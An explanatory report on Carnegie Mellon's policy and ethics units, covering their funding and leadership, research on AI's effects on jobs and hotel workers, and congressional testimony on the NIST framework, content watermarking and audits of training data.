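# Carnegie Mellon's policy and ethics units and their work on AI risk

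## The units, their money and their leaders

Carnegie Mellon University is a private research university in Pittsburgh, best known for computer science and robotics. Alongside the people who build AI systems there, a smaller group of economists, philosophers, designers and policy researchers studies how those systems affect workers, citizens and governments. They work in six overlapping units: a policy school, a center on technology and society, a Responsible AI initiative inside that center, an institute on public decision making, a measurement center that the university runs with a federal agency, and an ethics initiative that began with a law firm's gift.

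These units mostly study present harms, meaning damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as unfair decisions, lost jobs, privacy violations and deception. An example would be a county's screening software scoring a family as high-risk because the parents have often used public services, which leads a caseworker to open an investigation that a richer family would have escaped. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, malfunction or gradual erosion. For example, a small group with little training in biology might use an AI model to make and release an engineered virus. Researchers can study the first case from the county's records, but no records exist for the second, so they have to estimate the risk from tests, analogies and forecasts.

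The units' work often refers to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, published in January 2023. The framework guides any organization that builds or uses AI and divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible and under what rules. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means deciding which risks to address and addressing them. The framework sets no score that a system must reach, and its use is voluntary, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk* notes. This leaves a large gap between the framework's guidance and engineers' daily work, which Carnegie Mellon's researchers specialize in trying to fill.

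### The six units

Heinz College is Carnegie Mellon's school of information systems and public policy. Like other colleges at private universities, it gets its money from tuition, research grants and gifts. Its dean, like all the university's deans, reports to the provost, the chief academic officer. The college also houses two of the other units, the Block Center and the measurement center, so its dean is an important figure in both.

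The Block Center for Technology and Society studies the economic, organizational and policy effects of new technology. It began with a $15 million lead gift from Keith Block, then president and chief operating officer of the software company Salesforce, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley. Block, a graduate of the university, was on its board of trustees at the time. Carnegie Mellon University (2018) announced the gift that February and made the future of work the center's first subject. The center opened in 2019. According to the Block Center's *About Us* page, its mission includes policy that will "help ensure the benefits of technological change are more widely shared". Its *Our People* page lists a small staff of six, including two postdoctoral researchers and a master's student, and 115 affiliated experts who hold their posts elsewhere.

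The units use "responsible AI" to mean building and using AI so that it is accountable, transparent and fair to those it affects. The Block Center also houses a university-wide initiative of that name, which the School of Computer Science supports. According to the center's *Responsible AI* page, the initiative backs research projects and teaches "AI 101" sessions to labor unions, media professionals and government representatives. The center also writes there that the initiative "significantly influences policy", but this is its own assessment, and the passage names no law, rule or agency decision that the initiative changed.

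The AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, which develops AI tools for disaster management and public health, has the most money. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of US academic science, committed $20 million to it over five years. That averages $4 million a year, which must also support work at partner institutions such as Harvard, Howard and Texas A&M. Aupperlee and Kish, in *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making*, describe it as the first NSF-funded AI institute that the university has led, though its researchers had taken part in four others. Aarti Singh, a professor of machine learning, directs it, and Cleotilde Gonzalez, who studies how people decide, is research co-director. Its Carnegie Mellon faculty come mainly from the School of Computer Science and from Dietrich College, the university's college of humanities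 and social sciences, rather than from Heinz College.

NIST funds the measurement center, the AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), to develop better ways of testing AI systems. Both NIST and the university report that the agency awarded $6 million in September 2024, through a program for research that fits its objectives. NIST expects the center to support its in-house AI Innovation Lab. Carnegie Mellon placed AIMSEC in Heinz College and chose Ramayya Krishnan, then the college's dean, to coordinate its research. The center therefore answers to both the college and NIST, which has its own priorities.

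The K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies predates the Block Center. K&L Gates, a law firm with about 2,000 lawyers and many corporate clients, gave the university $10 million in 2016. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016), most of the gift supports work on the ethics and policy of AI and other computing through one senior and one junior professorship, three doctoral fellowships and an international conference every two years. The rest pays for undergraduate scholarships and an annual student prize. Alex John London, a philosopher, and Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, hold the two professorships and lead the initiative. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies* lists its concerns, which include fairness, individual autonomy, community empowerment, accountability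 and "mitigating risks". The last phrase is broad enough to include catastrophic risk but does not name it. The endowment also gives the initiative more freedom than a five-year federal grant would, because the professorships continue regardless of federal priorities.

The same people are involved in several of these units. Heidari helps to lead the ethics initiative, belongs to AIMSEC's faculty and has run a project funded by the Block Center. London advises the Block Center. Krishnan led Heinz College and the Block Center at the same time, and also took on AIMSEC. Because of this overlap, if two units report the same success with a federal agency, their reports should not count as independent confirmation.

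The university's technical work on how an adversary can make a model misbehave, and how to build models that resist such attacks, is done mainly in departments outside these six units. In its announcement of AIMSEC, Carnegie Mellon pointed to several of the groups involved. The Foundation and Language Model Center brings together faculty who evaluate the safety of generative AI. The Software Engineering Institute, a research center that works largely for the Defense Department, has one team that helps the military judge whether an AI system deserves trust and another that tracks security vulnerabilities in AI. The policy and technical sides are closest at AIMSEC, because its faculty includes computer-security researchers such as Lujo Bauer. A thin record on model attacks at the Block Center or Heinz College therefore partly reflects a division of labor, and is a poor measure of how much the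 university as a whole does.

### From seed grant to hearing room

The Block Center has six staff members, too few to do much research of its own. It uses an annual seed fund to pay professors elsewhere in the university to do research, then tries to bring the results to policymakers.

The Block Center's grants are small. Its *Call for Proposals* for 2024–2025 capped awards at $80,000, and past awards had averaged about $50,000. Each project was to last 12 months, with a brief update to the center's staff after six months and a final report at the end. A grant of that size might pay for a survey, a set of interviews or part of a graduate student's year, but it will not support a laboratory and is not meant to. The center asked for projects that would yield policy-relevant findings "within a short time horizon" and lead to a larger grant proposal.

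Many of the professors who win these grants work with an organization that has a decision to make, such as a county agency, a state commission or a union. The partner supplies data or access and is the first audience for the findings. The center then arranges workshops and meetings with officials, and one of its six staff members has policy coordination in the job title. The center hopes the work will lead to an invitation to advise a legislature, or to a larger sum from another funder.

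The case of Jodi Forlizzi, a professor of computer science and human-computer interaction, follows this path closely. In 2020, Forlizzi and two colleagues won seed money to work out automation policy with UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union, and the center renewed its support afterwards. Forlizzi later gave US senators four recommendations on AI in the workplace. This sequence fits the center's account of how it works but does not prove it, because Forlizzi is a senior figure in the field whom senators might well have called without any seed grant.

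A larger example of outside funding is NIST's $6 million award for AIMSEC. Before the award, the Block Center had worked with NIST on putting the Risk Management Framework into practice, and at least four of the Block Center's seed projects had started from the framework. Ken Holstein and Rayid Ghani, two of the professors behind those four projects, are among the faculty the Block Center lists as guiding the new center. The seed grants probably helped build a working relationship with NIST, but how much they contributed to the award is harder to judge. The university said it had several hundred faculty members working on safe and responsible AI, and NIST did not credit the seed fund in its announcement.

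The reporting rules make this kind of influence hard to trace. A team's final report, due after 12 months, can describe what the team found and whom it met. But a city council or federal agency that takes the advice will usually need longer than that to act, and the team doesn't have to report again.

The Block Center's *Block Seed Fund Awards* page has 56 entries for past projects, most of them undated. The title of the hotel automation project appears twice, and some other entries continue earlier work by the same people. The entries don't include dollar amounts, but at the usual $50,000 or so each, the fund would have paid out roughly $2.8 million for 56 awards.

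That is less than a fifth of the founding gift. The center funded twelve projects in 2020 and six for 2026–2027. At the same average per project, that is about $300,000 to $600,000 a year, compared with $4 million a year for the NSF institute. Early rounds funded work on pandemic supply chains and stock trading as well as algorithms, but all six awards in the Block Center's *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows* concern AI or the infrastructure behind it.

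### Three directors

For most of its life, the Block Center had the same head as Heinz College, which houses it. Krishnan, a professor of management science and information systems, became interim dean of the college in 2008 and dean in 2009, and was the center's founding faculty director. In 2023 the center gained an executive director, Steve Wray, whose job was to lead operations and help set strategy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Steve Wray Named Executive Director for CMU's Block Center*. Krishnan remained the center's public face. His dual role must have made it easy to get things done and left little distance between the center and its supervisor.

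Carnegie Mellon University's *Launching the Global Search for Dean of the Heinz College* (2024) announced the search for Krishnan's successor in September 2024, after Krishnan had announced plans to leave the deanship at the end of that academic year. Kirsten Martin became dean on July 1, 2025. She is a scholar of technology and business ethics who had directed the Technology Ethics Center at the University of Notre Dame, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. That same month, Krishnan also gave up the Block Center, and the university made Martin its interim faculty director. Krishnan kept the work with NIST, the Block Center's most valuable federal relationship, and Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)* now lists Krishnan as research director.

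Michael Luca became director in 2026, the first person to hold the post without also being dean. He is an economist at Heinz College who studies the design of online information environments, and he has a courtesy appointment in the Machine Learning Department. When he was appointed, polls showed majority support for regulating AI, and some technology executives were asking for rules themselves. In *Tech policy is at a crossroads*, Crow (2026) reported Luca's view that society needs a clearer picture of what a policy does once it takes effect, whichever path policymakers choose. Luca hopes the Block Center can provide this by bringing together experts from different disciplines.

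Luca emphasizes finding out whether policies work, which is somewhat different from the founders' aim of having the center invent them. An economist's tools work well for this when a rule is already in force and its results show up in data, as with a hiring law or a disclosure requirement. They help less with a rule meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened, because a year without a disaster looks much the same whether the rule worked or was never needed.

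## Research on AI and jobs

Employment suits the kind of evidence Luca wants, because people leave records when they take a job, lose one or claim unemployment benefits. It is also the units' largest research area. Most of this research addresses either how to find workers for new industries or how to stop workplace AI from making existing jobs worse. Researchers working on both problems assume that there will be jobs to fill or improve. Since 2025 the Block Center has led a project to find out how much AI is changing the availability of jobs.

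### Matching workers to new jobs

A company that opens a semiconductor plant in a region that has never had one has to recruit from other occupations, because almost nobody nearby will have done the work before. Before it builds, it wants to know whether enough people could make the move. Christophe Combemale, an assistant professor in engineering and public policy and at Heinz College, co-leads a Block Center initiative with Krishnan on this problem. *Workforce Supply Chains*, by Combemale, Krishnan and Wray, describes the resulting web-based tool, which covers more than 1,000 occupations.

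The tool starts with the skills each occupation requires, taken from O\*NET, a Labor Department database for which workers report the skills, abilities and knowledge their jobs demand. In *Tools for Regional Competitiveness to Meet an Era of Labor Scarcity*, Combemale (2023) argues that the cruder measures economists often use, such as years of education or pay, hide the differences a training program has to address. For example, a community college can't work out what to teach technicians just from knowing that they need "some college".

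The tool then compares other occupations with the job to be filled and scores how ready workers in each would be to move into it. In a pilot, Combemale compared radiologic technologists, who take X-rays and other scans in hospitals, with industrial technologists and concluded that factories might find some of their technical staff in healthcare.

Next, the user picks a minimum readiness score. A higher minimum leaves a smaller group of people, who would need less training to start. For the occupations that meet the minimum, the tool shows the number of workers, their demographics and their current wages in a chosen metropolitan area or state, or in the whole country. Wages matter because a person who already earns more than the new job pays has little reason to take it.

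Most of those people won't change occupation in any given year, however well their skills fit, so the tool also estimates how many will. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the Pittsburgh area may have more than 46,000 workers whose skills closely resemble an electrician's, but fewer than 3,000 of them change occupation in a year, and any single occupation tends to attract less than a tenth of those who do. That leaves under 300 potential new electricians a year. If workers received more training, employers could draw on a pool of more than 130,000, of whom over 8,000 change occupation each year. At the same rate, that would yield up to about 800 potential electricians a year.

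The last step is to compare this supply with the number of workers needed and list the skills that candidates most often lack. In an example with invented numbers, a battery plant needs 1,000 technicians within two years. Each year, 6% of suitable workers change occupation, and the plant attracts a tenth of them. Planners first count only the workers who could start almost immediately. Then they lower the minimum readiness and assume that local colleges will teach the missing skills.

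| Invented example | High minimum readiness, little training | Lower minimum readiness, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who qualify | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Change occupation each year | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Join the plant each year | 120 | 300 |
| Join over two years | 240 | 600 |
| Jobs still unfilled | 760 | 400 |

Training more than doubles the number of recruits but still leaves 400 jobs empty. To fill them from this pool, the plant would have to attract one in six of the people changing occupation instead of one in ten. It would probably have to pay more, and it would take many of these workers from other local employers. Otherwise the company could open in stages, redesign the jobs around more common skills, automate some of the work or build somewhere else. The tool is probably most valuable for spotting such a shortfall before construction starts, since planners may be tempted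 to answer any labor shortage with a new training course.

The reliability of the scores depends on whether similar skills predict which jobs workers move into. A worker can score well as a future electrician and still face a long apprenticeship and a licensing exam. At the pilot stage, Combemale warned against treating the tool as a final guide to decisions and listed checking the scores against actual job changes as remaining work. A later paper by Nikhil George, Combemale, Krishnan and Rahul Telang, summarized in the Block Center's *The Workforce Supply Chains Initiative*, uses the kind of data needed for this check, with skills taken from job postings and workers' moves from résumés.

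The team has applied its methods to battery production and semiconductors. In *Build It and They Will Come?* (2024), Elizaveta Gonchar, Combemale and Krishnan estimated how ready different regions were for the demand created by the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes US chipmaking. By then, investors had committed $231 billion to semiconductors and electronics. In its descriptions of the tool, the university names no company or agency that moved, delayed or redesigned a plant because of the results.

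Pittsburgh's new industry is robotics. In 2022 the federal Economic Development Administration awarded about $63 million to a coalition in southwestern Pennsylvania, with Carnegie Mellon among its members, to expand the region's robotics industry and train people to work in it. The Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing Institute, a Pittsburgh consortium that promotes factory robots and the training to run them, has helped fund the Workforce Supply Chains initiative. Under a proposal in Combemale's 2023 paper, regional officials could get more out of such money by requiring companies that apply for a grant to assess in advance how their technology will change the skills they need. Graduates of robotics training may install and maintain machines that take over other people's work, though. Carnegie Mellon summarizes the tool's results as showing that automation can close labor gaps but makes some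 skills harder to match.

### Hotel workers and the software that directs them

Forlizzi's work with UNITE HERE focused on people who were unhappy with the technology in their existing jobs. The union, which put its membership at almost 300,000 in a statement to the Senate, represents hotel housekeepers, cooks, food servers and bartenders. Forlizzi's team held workshops and interviews with hotel workers in 2020 and 2021, while the pandemic was speeding up automation in the industry. The team studied an automatic bartender and software that assigns tasks to housekeepers, and found that both made more work for some staff.

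Housekeepers are the clearest example of the extra work. They have a daily quota of rooms, and when they can choose the order, they pick one that is easier on their bodies. Room-assignment software changes the order to suit the hotel. Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* describes one such app, HotSOS Housekeeping, which ranks rooms using guests' checkouts, early check-in requests and VIP status. If a guest is waiting for a room on another floor, the housekeeper has to take a cart weighing 200 to 300 pounds down the hallway and into the elevator, and perhaps back again an hour later. The hotel gets that room sooner, but the housekeeper has less time to meet the same quota. Housekeepers repeatedly told Forlizzi's team that the software "wasted their time".

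For *Designing for Wellbeing*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues then interviewed unionized housekeepers about how they would change a widely used system of this kind. The workers wanted more control over their day, a clearer view of how the software assigns rooms, and a manageable workload, all of which a hotel could provide without giving up the software.

Journalists have found the same problem independently. Proof News reported that thousands of unionized hotel workers, from San Francisco to New York, had pushed back against such systems. At Marriott, according to Fortune, an app sent housekeepers back and forth between floors and past messy rooms just down the hall. They later went on strike, partly over new technology, and in 2018, before the Block Center had opened, won a contract that obliges management to give 165 days' notice before introducing more of it. The union had therefore identified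 the problem and won one remedy without the university's help. The researchers added a more systematic account and design ideas that a software company could use.

The research team had close ties to the union. Ben Begleiter of UNITE HERE co-wrote *Designing for Wellbeing* and an earlier literature review, *Charting the Automation of Hospitality* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023). These ties gave the team access to workers whom hotel managers might have kept away from them, but they also mean that one party to a labor dispute helped write the research. The team also can't tell from interviews with union members how common the problem is across the industry. The Russell Sage Foundation considers research on the extent and effects of these systems limited, and has given Forlizzi, Fox and three colleagues $75,000 for further interviews and a national survey of housekeepers.

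The National Science Foundation had meanwhile taken over as the main funder. Forlizzi (2022), in *Preparing hospitality workers and workplaces for the future of automation*, described the aim of the NSF project as making up for workers' lack of a voice in how hotels automate. That was also the theme in October 2023, when Forlizzi spoke at one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held to prepare for legislation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Forlizzi Briefs Senators on AI in the Workforce* lists four recommendations:

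- Involve workers in designing, developing and deploying new technology, and in the training for it.
- Create a process for developing "sustainable" AI and for working out which lessons apply generally and which are peculiar to one workplace.
- Build in sustainability from the start of product development.
- Make training in digital literacy easy to get.

The first follows directly from the hotel research, because a housekeeper could have told the designers about the elevators. The second is a sensible caution from someone whose evidence came largely from one industry. The case for digital literacy is weaker, at least for hotels, because the housekeepers understood the software well enough to explain what was wrong with it but lacked the power to change it. All four are also so general that a senator who agreed with them might still not know what to put in a bill.

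Senators also heard directly from the union. UNITE HERE (2023) submitted a statement to a separate forum on the workforce about a week later, on November 1, and complained of algorithmic management, robotics and surveillance. If an idea about hotel workers from these forums appeared in later legislation, it would be hard to tell which of the two sources it came from.

In 2024 Carnegie Mellon's researchers also advised IATSE, the union of stagehands and film and television crews. The Hollywood contract that its members ratified that July limits how studios can use AI. For example, a studio can't require crew members to write prompts for an AI system if the result would displace a colleague covered by the contract. The researchers may have helped the union understand the technology, but nothing public ties a particular clause to their advice. The union also had its own AI commission, set up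 in 2023, and a precedent in the AI protections that Hollywood's writers and actors won that year after long strikes.

### What experts expected, and the evidence by 2026

The most prominent study of AI and jobs co-led by a Carnegie Mellon professor came from outside the six units. In its 2021 defense authorization act, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to report on the subject. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, chaired the committee that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024).

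The committee regarded AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that would affect most industries at a pace that depended on how employers reorganized around it. Its members thought large productivity gains were possible if firms also invested in new skills and ways of working. They expected AI to make some kinds of expertise less valuable and others more so, and thought choices by employers and governments would help determine whether it replaced or assisted people. They declined to predict how many jobs would be lost. "Change is coming, but it's really hard to predict exactly what and when," Mitchell said, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Instead, the committee offered several scenarios for policymakers to prepare for and called for better and faster data on how AI was affecting work.

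The committee makes no forecast, but its view of expertise can be tested. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records through June 2026 from ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of US workers. They found no widespread job loss across the economy. But since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in occupations where AI can do much of the work and grown by about 10% in occupations less exposed to AI. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

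Employers seem to have opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and less through layoffs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published with the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where people use it more as an assistant. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on judgment learned through practice. This is close to what the National Academies committee had expected, but Brynjolfsson led both efforts, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

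The economists are cautious about attributing the gap to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for workers' education, some of the trends began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and Britain.

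### The 2025 project and the argument over timing

The Block Center now leads a large attempt to supply the data the committee wanted. The Sloan Foundation (2025), a private funder of scientific research, granted Carnegie Mellon $1,635,867 for the project, which the Block Center says will last two years. Combemale runs it with Martin Fleming of MIT FutureTech, a research lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Combemale justifies the project by arguing that studies that look back at a technology's effects may be too slow for AI.

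The work has four parts. One team is studying how companies adopt AI and how this changes their job requirements, and another is testing whether data from employers can reveal skill shortages early. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, are using 20 years of California's unemployment insurance records to see what happens to affected workers and whether job training helps them. The fourth part is an "Observatory of US Job Disruption", a public map of unemployment risk by county, occupation and industry.

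The University of Pittsburgh joined the project in June 2025 (Pittwire, *Pitt joined a multi-institutional team researching the impact of AI*, 2025). Morgan Frank, then an assistant professor there, had already built much of what such an observatory would need. Official statistics rarely show which occupations unemployed people come from, but state unemployment offices ask every claimant. During the pandemic, Frank's team phoned those offices, found out who kept the records and persuaded them to release the data (Pittwire, 2026). A Nobel laureate in economics had told Frank that asking for such data was a "silly question". In a 2025 paper, the team found that no single measure of AI exposure predicted job loss well, but that several measures combined could predict close to 20% of the changes.

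*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest result linked to the Sloan project so far. The link is likely but not certain, because Frank acknowledges a Sloan grant without saying which one. Fleming also co-authored papers on automation in 2026, but one of the most relevant, on how AI's abilities are spreading across office tasks, lists other funders.

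Frank and colleagues measured an occupation's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up substantially. Exposure averages about 7% in construction and 74% in computing and mathematics. They then estimated how likely a worker in each occupation was to claim unemployment benefits in a given month. Computing and office workers usually have a much lower risk than construction workers. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, well before ChatGPT came out in November, and the risk in exposed occupations leveled off afterwards. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates steeply that March. When the researchers accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that the graduating class of 2021 was already entering exposed jobs at a lower rate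 than earlier classes.

This is good evidence against blaming ChatGPT for the 2022 downturn, but weaker evidence about 2026, for two reasons. People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so a company that stops hiring graduates will hardly show up in benefit records. The LinkedIn data cover graduates but stop in December 2024, and the benefit records stop in October 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. Frank and colleagues say their own result describes the past and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

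The two teams disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither sees mass unemployment from AI, and both see trouble for young workers that began too early for AI to be the only cause. The most likely explanation is that interest rates and a hiring bubble in technology caused most of the early damage, and that AI is now adding to it in some office jobs, though nobody has measured well by how much. Separating AI's effect from the earlier causes would require records of which firms use AI and what happened to their workers. The adoption part of the Sloan project is meant to provide roughly that.

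The 2026 evidence also modestly supports the view that education still helps. Frank and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills AI can perform found their first jobs faster than their peers. The effect is small, and the course descriptions date from 2017 or earlier, so the finding offers little guidance to students choosing what to study now.

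### If the destination jobs disappear

Combemale designed the approach behind the Workforce Supply Chains tool for a country short of workers. According to the 2023 paper, job vacancies that January were 40% higher than at any point between 2000 and 2019. In such a market, a person who loses one job can usually find another, and the main obstacles are skills, distance and pay. The user enters the number of jobs to fill, and the tool works out everything else from that number.

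If AI reduces the number of jobs in many occupations at once, the tool's results become misleading. Suppose a region's insurance companies lay off 5,000 office workers. More people are then looking for a new occupation, so a planner staffing a battery plant would see the labor supply improve. The tool measures only whether employers can find workers, so it doesn't count the larger number of people who apply to the plant and aren't hired.

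Matching people by skill has a further weakness, because the easiest moves are between occupations that need similar skills, and AI often affects those occupations in similar ways. A customer service representative might need little training to become an administrative assistant, but a model that handles complaints by email can probably also schedule meetings and draft letters. Construction is much less exposed, but also much further from what the representative knows how to do. The safest occupations to move into would therefore tend to need the most training.

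How serious this becomes depends partly on how broadly AI improves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the paper with Fleming on office tasks, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept AI's output without edits on more than 6,000 tasks that involve text. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Because AI was improving at short and long tasks at the same time, and in nearly every field, Mertens and colleagues expect workers and governments to see the change coming. They also expect displaced workers to have fewer kinds of work to move into that AI can't do.

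Jobs may disappear more slowly than this suggests. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, another paper with Fleming, point out that each further gain in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, so a company may find it cheapest to automate most of a task and keep people for the hard cases. In their study of computer vision, individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for tasks the technology could affect. But that figure assumes each firm develops its own system. When many firms share a system, as most already do with language models, they split the cost, and automating most of a task makes sense far more often.

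Companies also adopt AI more slowly than they could. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, based on a nationally representative survey of US workers, shows that people use generative AI in many occupations, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers do. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust but protects them only weakly, because a company can adopt a system much faster than a 45-year-old office worker can retrain as an electrician.

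For now the tool still suits the problem its makers built it for. Power grids and factories need workers, and Carnegie Mellon's researchers think people in declining occupations could fill some of those jobs quickly. The tool is least useful for graduates who can't get a first job, the group identified in the 2026 evidence, because it counts candidates by the occupation they already have.

Forlizzi's approach depends on the same assumption in a different way. Housekeepers could win 165 days' notice from Marriott because it couldn't clean its rooms without them. Workers an employer no longer needs have much less to bargain with. If employers across the economy stopped needing workers, people could lose influence over far more than their working conditions.

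If AI left far fewer job openings, displaced workers would need income, and possibly a different kind of public support, more than a better match. Combemale's coauthors have started to look at this. Laurence Ales, Combemale and Krishnan have written about where workers are likely to look for jobs if generative AI displaces them, and the UCLA team plans to study unemployment insurance as well as training. The team's 20 years of records will come almost entirely from a period when most people who lost a job could find another, so even if the records show that retraining clearly worked then, it might not work when there are far fewer openings.

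## Testimony and advice in Washington

Congress wanted advice on AI long before projects like these could deliver results. On September 12, 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on how little companies disclosed about their AI systems. Krishnan, then dean of Heinz College and head of the Block Center, was one of four witnesses. The other three represented two technology trade associations and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video.

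In *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data Security*, Krishnan (2023) asked Congress for a binding risk framework for federal agencies, labels on AI-made content, audited records of training data, test reports for AI used in high-stakes decisions, and a national team to respond when AI systems fail. He spoke for himself, not for the National AI Advisory Committee, to which he belonged.

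### Binding agencies to the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so a federal agency can buy or build an AI system without applying it. Krishnan wanted Congress to require every agency to apply it when designing, developing, buying, using or managing AI. He expected the practice to spread beyond government, presumably because companies that sell to agencies would have to produce evidence about their products.

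Even a binding framework would set no minimum score, so an agency could record a fraud detector's high error rate, make an official responsible for it and still use the detector. Victoria Espinel of BSA, a trade association for business-software companies, supported the government's use of the framework but told the senators it was not enough. She wanted a law requiring companies to assess the impact of their high-risk systems.

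Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas had proposed binding agencies before Krishnan did. He told the witnesses that he had already written an amendment to the annual defense bill with that aim, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Moran and Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill in November 2023, but it died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

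In March 2024 the White House budget office ordered agencies to test and assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety, but it only encouraged them to draw on the NIST framework, which Krishnan wanted to make mandatory. The Trump administration replaced that order in April 2025 but kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. In its AI Action Plan that July, it called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. That points to a weakness in Krishnan's plan, since a law binding agencies to the framework would bind them to a document that each new administration can rewrite.

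### Labels for AI-made content

Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the full committee, told the hearing about a family in her state who got a call from a scammer who had used AI to imitate their daughter's voice and wanted $10,000. Krishnan proposed a law covering every model that produces text, images, audio or video, including open-source models. Developers would have to mark the output and supply a tool that detects the mark. He thought AI companies would benefit too, because they train models on material from the internet and need to know how much of it came from other models.

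A developer can attach a provenance record to a file, showing where it came from and how people edited it, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record. A watermark is harder to lose because it is a pattern in the content itself. Images and audio have plenty of room for a pattern that people won't notice. Text has much less, and Krishnan conceded that marking it "remains a challenge".

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes one method. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green", and the model favors green words. A detector that knows the rule counts them. If the rule marks half the vocabulary and 70% of the model's words are green, a 200-word passage would contain about 140 green words. A human writer would use about 100, give or take 7, so the passage would almost certainly be the model's.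 If a student then has another program paraphrase the passage and only a quarter of the excess green words remain, the count drops to about 110, and nearly one human passage in ten would score that high by chance.

Google has since put a text watermark into its Gemini chatbot. When it released the code in 2024, it acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation makes the mark much harder to detect. Open-source models are a worse problem, because anyone running a copy can delete the code that adds the watermark. A labeling law would therefore mostly mark the work of people who aren't trying to hide anything. It could still help a newspaper or social network sort the large volume of material from mainstream products, as long as readers didn't start to assume that anything without a label was real.

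In an executive order of October 30, 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to develop standards for labeling AI content. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, Krishnan called the order a "comprehensive" first step, although its standards were voluntary for companies and he had asked for a legal requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cantwell and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had both attended the hearing, sponsored a bill on watermarks and provenance in 2024, but that Congress did not pass it.

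The closest match to Krishnan's proposal is a 2024 California law that requires large AI providers to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text, and lawmakers later moved its start date to August 2026. The resemblance is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the law, because major AI companies had promised to develop watermarks before Krishnan testified, and two senators wrote to the White House about standards for AI-made content on the day of the hearing.

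### Audits of training data and finished systems

The leading developers of closed models would not disclose what data they had used or how they had trained their models to avoid harmful answers. Krishnan wanted them to document where the data came from, what rights they had to it and how they had checked it for bias. An outside auditor would verify the document, as accountants verify a company's financial statements. Krishnan compared the audited document to a nutrition label. He also wanted data owners to be able to opt out, even after a company had collected their data.

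An auditor can check whether a company has kept honest records, but checking its rights to billions of web pages is much harder, partly because the courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. Opting out after a model has been trained is also difficult, because a developer can delete a song from its dataset but usually can't remove what the model has learned from it without retraining it.

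When Senator John Hickenlooper, the subcommittee's chairman, asked about artists' rights, Krishnan pointed to software from the University of Chicago. It makes changes to an image that people can't see but that stop a model from learning the artist's style, so a developer who wanted a usable copy would have to buy a license. The software protects only work that artists treat before publishing it, and developers may find ways around it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, but doesn't require an audit.

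Good records of the data wouldn't show whether the finished system works. Krishnan wanted AI systems for fields such as health care, hiring and criminal justice to have a validation report before anyone used them. NIST would write test standards for each field. The developer would state what the system was for and how reliable it should be, and an auditor would test it against those claims. His model was Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods for safety. For software that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, for example, the auditor might run it on records from hospitals whose data the developer had never used and check whether it missed more cases among some groups of patients than others.

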